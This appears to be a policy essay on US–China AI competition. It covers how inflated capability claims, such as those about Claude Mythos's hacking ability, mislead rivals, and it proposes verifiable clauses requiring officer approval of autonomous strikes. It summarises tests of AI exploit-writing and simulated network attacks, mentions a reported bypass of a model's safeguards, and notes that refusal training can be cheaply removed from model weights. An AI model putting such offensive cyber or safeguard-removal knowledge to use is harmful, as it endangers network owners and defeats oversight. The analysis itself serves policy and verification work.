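The United States twice overestimated Soviet weapons in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew ten new M-4 bombers past, then brought them round again with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. Based on such sightings and estimates of factory space, American analysts projected that the Soviets would build huge numbers of bombers. The analysts made similar projections for intercontinental missiles after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957.

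| Soviet weapon | High American projection | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | About 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 500 by 1961 or 1962 | Probably four ready to launch in September 1961 |

Many people gained from the higher figures. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, tended to give higher estimates than the army and navy. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

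Spy planes and then satellites exposed the errors, but only after the errors had affected policy. In 1956, Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. By the later 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons to build them, but Khrushchev's boasts had made it easier to argue for the American build-up, which left the Soviet Union far behind.

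When a company sells an AI model, thousands of outsiders can try it, so the company's claims are easier to test in that respect than Khrushchev's claims about his missiles were. But American satellites could eventually photograph the Soviet launch sites, and a model's ability to break into a radar network can't be checked that way.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A true claim can also mislead. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia chip time, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments.

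The $5.6 million figure got much more attention than the qualification. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many commentators compared the figure with the entire budgets of American laboratories and concluded that China no longer needed expensive chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, although a company can use its servers for many models.

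Some Americans went to the other extreme and accused DeepSeek of lying. But the company had reported only part of its costs and said what it left out, and its models were efficient. An official who asked what the figure covered would have avoided both mistakes.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

An important recent test of these ideas began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before other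 models caught up.

Anthropic had a lot to gain from the announcement, which advertised its technology during its legal fight with the Pentagon and supported its argument that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". In Beijing, that phrase could make even an accurate report of a new capability sound like a threat.

But the restricted release also cost Anthropic sales, and it gave the model to people who could contradict the company. Google is a direct competitor, and the British government tested Mythos too. A developer with an ordinary model would have been unwise to let them examine it. Anthropic's partners were less independent, since it was offering them and other participants up to $100 million in free use.

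Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They could describe very few of the flaws because more than 99 per cent were still unpatched, and they conceded that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly address this, they published digital fingerprints of reports they were keeping secret. Until Anthropic releases a report, its fingerprint proves only that the company had written something. After the release, outsiders can check that the report existed in April and that nobody has altered it since.

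Human reviewers had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Carlini and colleagues suggested that, if this rate held, Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But the reviewers were Anthropic's own contractors. The company had also first sent them the reports that seemed most serious, so the rate might be lower for the rest.

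The most striking result concerned *exploits*, or working methods of attacking a flaw. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos wrote 181. But Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, relays one researcher's complaint that the attack worked only with some common security features disabled. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on an online forum, points to a test in which Mythos fully succeeded 72 per cent of the time, nearly always using the same two bugs. Developers had already fixed both, and when Anthropic removed them, the rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

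### What outsiders found

The British tests are the best evidence that Mythos was a real advance. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

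These networks were easier targets than a well-run military system. The testers gave Mythos access to the networks, nobody was defending them, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but the institute could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against strong defences.

In April, Mythos also failed a second simulation, an attack on the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. That failure could have reassured an official worried about power stations. But by May, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had completed the industrial attack in three of ten attempts and the company attack in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three. The networks still had no defenders, but anyone who had discounted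 Anthropic's claims because of the April failure would have had to revise that judgement within weeks.

The main sceptical experiment is in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, also had something to gain, because it sells an AI security system that competes with this use of Mythos. AISLE isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models tested detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one small model identified most of a subtle flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

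Finding a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models had received detailed hints. In a follow-up test, most of them also wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. None reproduced the cleverest part of Mythos's attack, which split instructions too long for one request across 15. Fort admits that the experiments don't show small models carrying out such an attack from start to finish. But they do suggest that a rival with good engineers and freely available models could do more of this work than Anthropic's announcement implied.

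Sceptics can exaggerate too. Newport cites a report from the head of Hugging Face that small models found the same flaws, then presents Fort's experiment as a further finding. But the words he quotes from the first report also appear in Fort's article, so both almost certainly describe the same test. An analyst who counted them as separate tests would discount Mythos too heavily.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, including about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits. From those tests it estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but those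 organisations were also spending much more on looking for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Mythos did much less well on curl, a widely used data-transfer program that experts had already checked very thoroughly. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In November, curl's lead developer, Stenberg, described a later batch of reports from an Anthropic scanning service in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Of the 45 security flaws the service claimed to find, his team confirmed five, all minor, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. This is weak evidence about Mythos itself, because Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses and the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw. But it does show that a company's count of "vulnerabilities" can shrink by almost nine tenths when the software's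 maintainers examine it.

Anthropic's warning was therefore mostly accurate. Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks, and outsiders confirmed this within weeks. The announcement was less convincing in implying that only a model like Mythos could find such flaws. It also described no successful attack on a well-defended network, though readers could easily imagine one. Anthropic's lead over competitors was brief. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming the newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

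### The June export directive

On 10 June, Amodei called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the danger that advanced models pose to national security. Two days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the episode on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

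The directive was better evidence of officials' worry than of what Mythos could do. Its immediate cause was a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised with the White House. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and argued that models already on the market posed the same risk. Still, an official in Beijing might have taken the directive as proof that Washington had confirmed Anthropic's claims, because the government evidently took the danger seriously enough to harm an American company and cut off allies.

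The worry also faded quickly, or other interests outweighed it. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). More worryingly for Beijing, Chatham House also mentions reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. If true, this is stronger evidence of a usable weapon than any benchmark, because the NSA has its own expert hackers and would have little use for a model that only performed well in simulations.

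### How Beijing reacted

Few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims in April, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Some people in China added to the alarm. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and urged China to build an equivalent. Like the US Air Force in the 1950s, or the Chinese military engineers who wrote about AlphaGo, Zhou stood to gain if his government took the foreign threat seriously.

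By August, Chinese officials were worried too. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times that relied on unnamed sources, said they feared the United States might use models like Mythos as offensive weapons. They also asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers, but officials were preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington took measures against Chinese AI companies.

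The clearest official statement was a 13 September article in which Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, warned about American models. He named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

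Chen had his own reasons to sound alarmed, as he used the article to ask for more party control of AI and stricter government supervision, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes his first concern as a political one, that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. Still, his warning about hacking was fairly close to the evidence. He described what the models could do, included OpenAI's as well as the most publicised one, and did not make up an attack.

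Chinese state media meanwhile dismissed Amodei's September call for slower progress. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily thought one aim was to keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. These reactions need not contradict Chen's warning, because a reader can reasonably believe a company's test results and distrust its policy advice. Independent testers had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, but nobody can test Amodei's motives in the same way.

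Chinese researchers could hold both views too. Zhang quotes Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI but expects AI to match his own specialised programming within six months to a year. The risk is that people who distrust Anthropic's motives will also come to distrust its measurements. Zhang's subtitle mentions "the boy who cried wolf", a story in which villagers ignore a true warning because the earlier ones were false.

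### When officials do the boasting

Governments also exaggerate, and rivals can't dismiss their claims as advertising. Trump has put the American lead over China at a year or more, about twice ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. On 14 September, he said that the United States was leading China and that "very negative forces" were exaggerating AI's dangers. In August, The Business Times reported that a White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, had spoken of efforts "to widen the gap between America and the rest of the world".

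A president risks little by making such claims, which please voters and investors. They may also deter a rival, but they make it harder to reassure one. Chinese officials who think they are six months behind might expect to catch up before the US lead becomes dangerous, but they have less reason to wait if they believe Trump's claims.

The size of a lead also depends on the task. American companies could be a year ahead in one kind of model and only weeks ahead in another, and the Pentagon might take two years to put either into a weapon. Trump's figure is therefore hard to check and is a poor measure of military power. Chinese analysts would do better to look at which AI systems American forces are using.

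### Whether fear could lead to an attack

The most serious danger, and the one that worries Patell and Guest, is an attack by a rival that believes the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such a rival might even accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its survival.

An exaggerated announcement could make attacking look better to a rival by raising its estimate of the chance that the United States is about to gain such an advantage. In the earlier example, the rival would attack if it saw a risk above 5 per cent. It saw a 10 per cent risk, partly because it put that chance at 40 per cent. If it had put the chance at 15 per cent, the risk would have been just under 4 per cent, and it would have waited.

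Analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. They hoped the threat would deter such bids. But states would need to know which projects are dangerous, and a developer that exaggerates what its AI can do could make itself a target.

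Zachary Burdette and colleagues, among others, consider preventive war unlikely. One reason to doubt it would happen is that an American advantage would be decisive only if it protected the United States from unacceptable retaliation. Patell and Guest explain that this would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. A country that had found and disabled most of China's nuclear missiles would still have to worry about the rest. Chinese leaders who understand this have less reason to fear a sudden American victory, and much to lose by starting a war with a nuclear power.

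An attack might also achieve little. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it. The attack would probably only delay the project, and would give the United States a strong reason to finish it and use it. Stealing the model or building a similar one would usually be safer.

States that feared a rival's weapons programme have only sometimes attacked it. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. During the missile gap, the United States thought that the nuclear-armed Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and built more missiles in response. American officials later considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test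 in 1964, but decided against it.

Covert sabotage therefore seems more plausible than open war, because the attacker would lose less and would not need to be as afraid to think it worthwhile. Sabotage is also harder to tell from an accident or a crime. A Chinese agency that damaged an American training run might hope that the company would blame its own software.

China's known reactions to Mythos have been much milder, mainly public warnings, plans for possible sanctions, and calls for more supervision and a Chinese equivalent. Patell and Guest add that frightened governments may develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. A defence ministry that believed an American company's boast might cut short tests of its own targeting software, or stop requiring an officer to approve each strike because approval took too long.

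## How to make a joint promise stronger

A frightened defence ministry is less likely to abandon its safeguards if it has good reason to think its rival is keeping similar ones. The rival government and its suppliers can provide that reason in several ways, from a shared press statement, which takes almost no effort, to a law, which may take years to pass.

| Measure | What it adds | What it costs | What it leaves open |
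|---|---|---|---|
| Matching public statements | One text that critics can quote against both sides | Almost nothing | Whether anyone means it |
| Published contract limits | Exact wording, and a supplier with something to lose | Some secrecy and freedom to bargain | Later amendments; other suppliers |
| Statute | A rule that outlasts a president | Time, votes and flexibility in war | Waivers; secret programmes |
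| Outside testing | Evidence of how a system behaves | Money; exposure of weaknesses | Whether the army uses the version that passed |
| Companies in incident channels | Early facts from whoever finds an accident | Lawsuits and embarrassment | Spying that a government passes off as an accident |
| Rules in the documents that define a model's behaviour | A model that may refuse a forbidden order | Some mistaken refusals of lawful orders | Copies that someone has retrained |

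### Statements and contracts

The easiest improvement would be for the American and Chinese governments to publish the same sentence. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows that Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen differed. With a shared text, diplomats from the two countries could at least accuse each other of breaking the same rule, and suppliers could repeat the text word for word.

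Other statements can undo the effect of a joint promise. In the interview announcing the understanding, Bessent also blamed Chinese models for "any SI-based attack that you see", according to Frudd. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a promise that plainly contradicts a state's conduct can discredit both the rule and the state.

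Published contract limits are more useful to a rival, provided the company's summary matches the contract. In July 2026, OpenAI listed among its contractual restrictions "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* explained. A Chinese lawyer who read only the July statement would think the limit is much stronger than it is. OpenAI could remove the doubt by persuading the Pentagon to sign a contract with the July wording.

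OpenAI's cloud safety software includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, which it argues let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. It does not supply models for "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone, because someone might use the models in autonomous weapons. The classifiers could catch an officer at headquarters asking for a forbidden attack plan, but not a drone running another company's software.

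Contracts can also change quickly. Within days of its first deal, OpenAI added terms that came with the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies would not use the service, The Intercept (2026) reported. The two parties could loosen the contract just as quickly. A clause requiring public notice of any change, say 90 days ahead, would give a rival time to react.

Outsiders now learn about many of these terms by accident. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle (2026) explains in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Pentagon has good reason to keep some details secret, such as which units use a model, but publishing a clause about human approval would reveal very little about how an army fights.

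### What Congress has and hasn't done

By late November 2026, Congress had not passed either of Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human responsibility in military AI, Frudd reported. But Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft's rules on autonomous weapons mostly follow a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but include substantial parts of the bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules.

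The draft would write the Pentagon's existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It still would not require an officer to approve each attack, but it would make the phrase more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but the ban would not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets.

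The record-keeping requirement would matter most to a rival because it would create evidence that somebody could later inspect. However, the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

None of this is law yet. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the draft in July because they opposed the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version 216 to 212, which most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The provisions could still return after that, because Democrats won both chambers in November and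 Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. Trump could veto them. After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

Exceptions can weaken even a stricter bill. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human involvement, according to SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*. But the defence secretary could waive the ban for a year at a time in "extraordinary circumstances", and would tell Congress only afterwards, partly in secret. Without the bill there would be no statutory ban to waive, so Fleetwood's hostile newsletter article, *New Bill Opens Door for Killer AI Weapons*, is unfair to treat the waiver as permission to build such weapons. Still, Beijing could not tell a secretly waived ban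 from one in force. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to announce every waiver without naming the weapon.

Some weapons may also escape scrutiny because very few legislators know about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending the defence secretary's power to tell only a handful of members of Congress about the most secret programmes, at least for weapons that AI helped to design. They concede that this might alarm rivals, as might a new directive on autonomous weapons.

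Suppliers can also lobby for a law, which would be harder for them to drop than a policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and raises the question of which uses the company means. OpenAI's support commits it to very little until it specifies those uses.

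The rules for the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command may come before a law. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander for Trump to nominate by early January and to set up the command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command's first published rules could define human involvement, and suppliers could copy that definition into their contracts.

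### Confidence-building measures

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the risk of accidental war without first giving up their weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules for encounters between their ships. Such steps, which diplomats call *confidence-building measures*, make a rival's behaviour easier to predict, so they can support a promise of restraint even when neither side trusts the other.

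Horowitz and Scharre proposed several measures for military AI, including publishing how armed forces test their systems, keeping autonomous weapons out of disputed areas, and marking vehicles to show their level of autonomy. Their most promising idea is an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, perhaps with a rule that none fires first. Each side could see whether the other's drone boats keep their distance, even though it cannot read their code. At least one senior Chinese officer, Zhou Bo, called for similar measures in 2020. But CNAS points out that the United States and China already had agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, signed in 1998 and 2014, and dangerous incidents continued.

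Those proposals mostly concern governments, but *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives companies a larger part. It reports on a workshop that OpenAI ran with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and its co-authors include staff of Anthropic and Microsoft. It recommends hotlines, joint exercises, labelling AI-generated content, sharing incident reports and test data, and publishing *system cards*, which describe what a model can do and how it failed in tests. Companies would have to take part in many of these measures because they, rather than governments, develop most of the models.

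Such measures are usually voluntary and easy to change or discard. Shoker and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes governments more willing to try them, but it also gives a rival less reason to rely on them.

Governments and companies have adopted some of these ideas. The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons matches one of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles the hotlines on both lists. Leading American developers routinely publish system cards and let outsiders test some models. But Washington and Beijing have announced no agreement on encounters between autonomous weapons and no joint tests of military AI, so the companies' system cards and outside tests mostly inform customers and friendly governments.

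Both sides need to trust the tester. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast. This may help American officials, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept the word of an agency that spies on them. A neutral country's institute would be more convincing, if both sides gave it access. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, OpenAI offered tools and training to the bodies that oversee national security agencies. Overseers need the knowledge, but it would come from a company whose products they have to judge.

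Incident channels depend on companies to report accidents, but a company whose test agent had broken into a Chinese network would have good reasons to stay silent, including the risk of lawsuits and a fall in its share price. Governments could require companies to report within a day and give some protection to those that do. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s, under which pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

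### Rules inside the model

A developer can also write a promise into its *model specification*, the document that sets out how it wants a model to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the United Nations Charter and in a 1972 communiqué with China. A model trained to follow this rule might refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government.

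Patell and Guest think the rule would be a modest signal of restraint even if American officials could easily get around it. The government could strengthen the signal by publishing a procedure for changing the rule, restricting access to copies of the model that lack the rule, and auditing the use of those copies. For a promise about strikes, the specification could forbid the model from releasing a weapon against people unless an officer has approved the attack.

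The Pentagon's own preferences may be an obstacle. It asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The request may be innocent, since a bomb disposal team needs a model that will discuss explosives. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, training a model to refuse lawful military tasks can be grounds for excluding its developer. A developer would therefore be wise to get the Pentagon's written consent to the rule. That consent would also turn the rule from a company policy into a joint promise.

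### Chemical plants and drug laboratories

Governments have asked other civilian industries to accept international inspectors to support a ban on weapons. The chemical industry agreed, and the drug industry mostly refused.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, bans chemical weapons completely. Its inspectors visit commercial plants because some ingredients of pesticides and inks can also be used to make poison gas. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most of the American industry, advised negotiators for more than a decade and helped design the inspections. Its members opened plants for trial runs. The resulting inspection rules include *managed access*, under which a company can cover equipment or put away documents if it finds another way to show that it is not making weapons.

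The companies had selfish reasons to help. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty.

Even so, industry support alone was not enough to get the treaty approved. The association already backed it in September 1996, when the Clinton administration called off a Senate vote it expected to lose. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 the following April, after Bob Dole, a prominent opponent, had changed his mind and the administration had agreed on conditions with Republican leaders. The companies made it much harder for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business, but they could not ensure that the United States would apply the treaty as strictly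 as it was written. A 1998 law lets the president refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American drug companies' association opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions, with strong safeguards. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the way it grows one, and an inspector could obtain that secret by taking a swab.

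In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger business secrets and the country's defences against germ weapons. The companies' objections had helped to weaken the draft and gave the government one of its public reasons for rejecting it. But the government also had other reasons, including secret biodefence projects that journalists revealed a few weeks later. European drug companies raised similar objections, but European governments supported the protocol anyway.

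In both cases, industry changed how politically difficult an agreement was, but governments decided whether to make one. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and AI differs from both in important ways.

American chemical companies gave up almost no business by supporting a ban on chemical weapons. In 1990, Occidental Chemical and Mobay even refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas, but neither company needed the sale. AI companies have more money at stake because they sell to the armed forces that a joint promise would restrict, and that market is growing.

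AI is also physically more like a microbe than a nerve agent, because anyone can copy a model in minutes and delete it without leaving a residue. A useful stock of nerve gas, by contrast, requires tonnes of listed ingredients, which inspectors can weigh. Chemical weapons are also illegal, so a single shell proves a breach. The Shenzhen understanding allows AI weapons and requires only human involvement, so an inspector would have to establish what an officer did before a strike.

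A joint promise is in one way easier for AI than for chemicals, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while the chemical inspectors' list of commercial sites runs to thousands. Several of the AI companies' chief executives have already called for shared rules.

### What inspectors could not establish

Checks for breaches can expose unrelated secrets. A log of approved strikes might reveal where an army's sensors are or how quickly its officers decide. Sharing even general information can be risky, because a rival that learns better ways to test its AI may build more effective weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre point out. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, urged American negotiators in November to consider what China would give in return for any information, according to Broadband Breakfast.

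Managed access and sampling can both limit how much secret information an inspection exposes. Suppose an army carried out 1,000 strikes, 50 of them without an officer's approval. Inspectors who examined 60 records at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and the other 940 records would stay secret. Sampling fails if the army has forged the records or left strikes out.

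Proving that no hidden system exists is much harder. In September 2017, chemical weapons inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed every weapon it had declared. Their job was to check only those weapons. Five months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in Russia, to poison a former spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

Patell and Guest think that ruling out a secret AI model might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country. Such tracking could reveal a data centre big enough to train an advanced model, but not a finished program that steers a drone from a chip the size of a thumbnail. A search that finds nothing is therefore only mildly reassuring. If an official sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a secret unit of fully autonomous drones, and spies would find such a unit 40 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers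 the chance only to about 20 per cent.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, as Patell and Guest note, so a model that passes a test in January may no longer refuse by March. Inspectors could compare the file they tested with the one in use, but only if the army showed them the right machine. Keeping the weights in the company's cloud would make retraining harder, but weapons that must work without a connection could not use the model.

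A lock built into the weapon might be harder to bypass than a rule in its software. US nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent anyone from firing them without a code. But as Patell and Guest observe, these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole, because the government holds the codes. A similar lock on a drone would reassure a rival about a reckless captain, but not about a president who had decided to break the promise.

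### The Shenzhen promise, rewritten

The US and Chinese governments and their suppliers could still turn the Trump–Xi understanding that Bessent described into a promise an official could judge. The eight clauses below are one way to do that.

> 1. The United States and China make this promise for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and for any company that operates weapons on their orders.

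This makes clear who has promised. A ministry could not escape the rule by hiring a contractor to fly the drones. The rule does not cover an ally acting alone, or a militia that has downloaded an open model.

> 2. No weapon whose software can select targets will attack people, or anything with people in it, until an officer who has seen the evidence approves that attack. Approving an area or a type of target is not enough, and neither is failing to object.

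With this clause, nobody would have to argue about what "involved", "major" or "SI" means. An admiral who sent 500 drones to choose their own targets in a port would clearly have broken the promise. The clause goes further than either government's current rules, and both might refuse it. They could instead let an officer approve attacks in a small area for up to an hour, with a maximum number of attacks. That would allow far more killing without approval for each attack, but a rival would at least know the limit.

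> 3. The rule applies in peace and war, and when a weapon loses contact with its operators. It also covers cyberattacks that could cut off electricity, water or hospital care. The only exception is automatic defence against missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft.

Bessent's account of the promise mentioned no conditions, so either side could have claimed that self-defence or war suspended it. This clause rules out that claim, but armies would give up a lot by accepting it. They want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam radio links, and under this clause a jammed drone could not attack a crewed ship. A government planning to ignore the promise in wartime could easily sign the clause, so the clauses that follow are needed too.

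> 4. Every developer, cloud host and integrator that works on these weapons will have the rule in its contract. Each company may refuse work that breaks the rule, and may report a breach to a named public body, without losing other government business.

If every contract contained the same rule, a government could not avoid it simply by changing suppliers. Protecting companies that refuse would also make a company's agreement stronger evidence, at least in the United States. A Chinese company could not count on such protection, so its signature would be weaker evidence, and American officials would have to rely more on records and inspections. Those officials would also have to promise not to use a list of Chinese suppliers for sanctions, or Beijing would never provide one.

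> 5. Each weapon will need a signal from an officer before it attacks, and will record who approved the attack, when and on what evidence. Developers will put the same rule in their published model specifications, and each government will register every copy of a model that lacks the rule.

An integrator could no longer build a system that fires unless somebody objects within 30 seconds. The record would not show whether the officer had thought carefully before approving, but 200 approvals in an hour would suggest that the officer had not. A government could still keep an unregistered copy, but it would need engineers and officers to hide it, and any of them might talk.

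> 6. Each side will send the other a daily digital fingerprint of its approval records. If either side suspects a breach, it will choose which attacks to check, and inspectors from a third country will examine the records of those attacks. The army being inspected may hide anything unrelated to approval.

The fingerprints would show if anyone had altered the records later, without revealing anything about the strikes. Letting the complaining side choose the attacks helps expose missing records, because a country usually knows which attacks have hit it or its friends. No inspector would visit during a war between the United States and China, but the clause would work for exercises, for wars against others and after a ceasefire. Each side would therefore go into a crisis with some evidence of how the other normally behaves.

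> 7. If a company learns that its system has attacked without approval or has entered a network in the other country, it will tell its government within 24 hours. That government will report the incident through the incident channel within 24 hours of being told.

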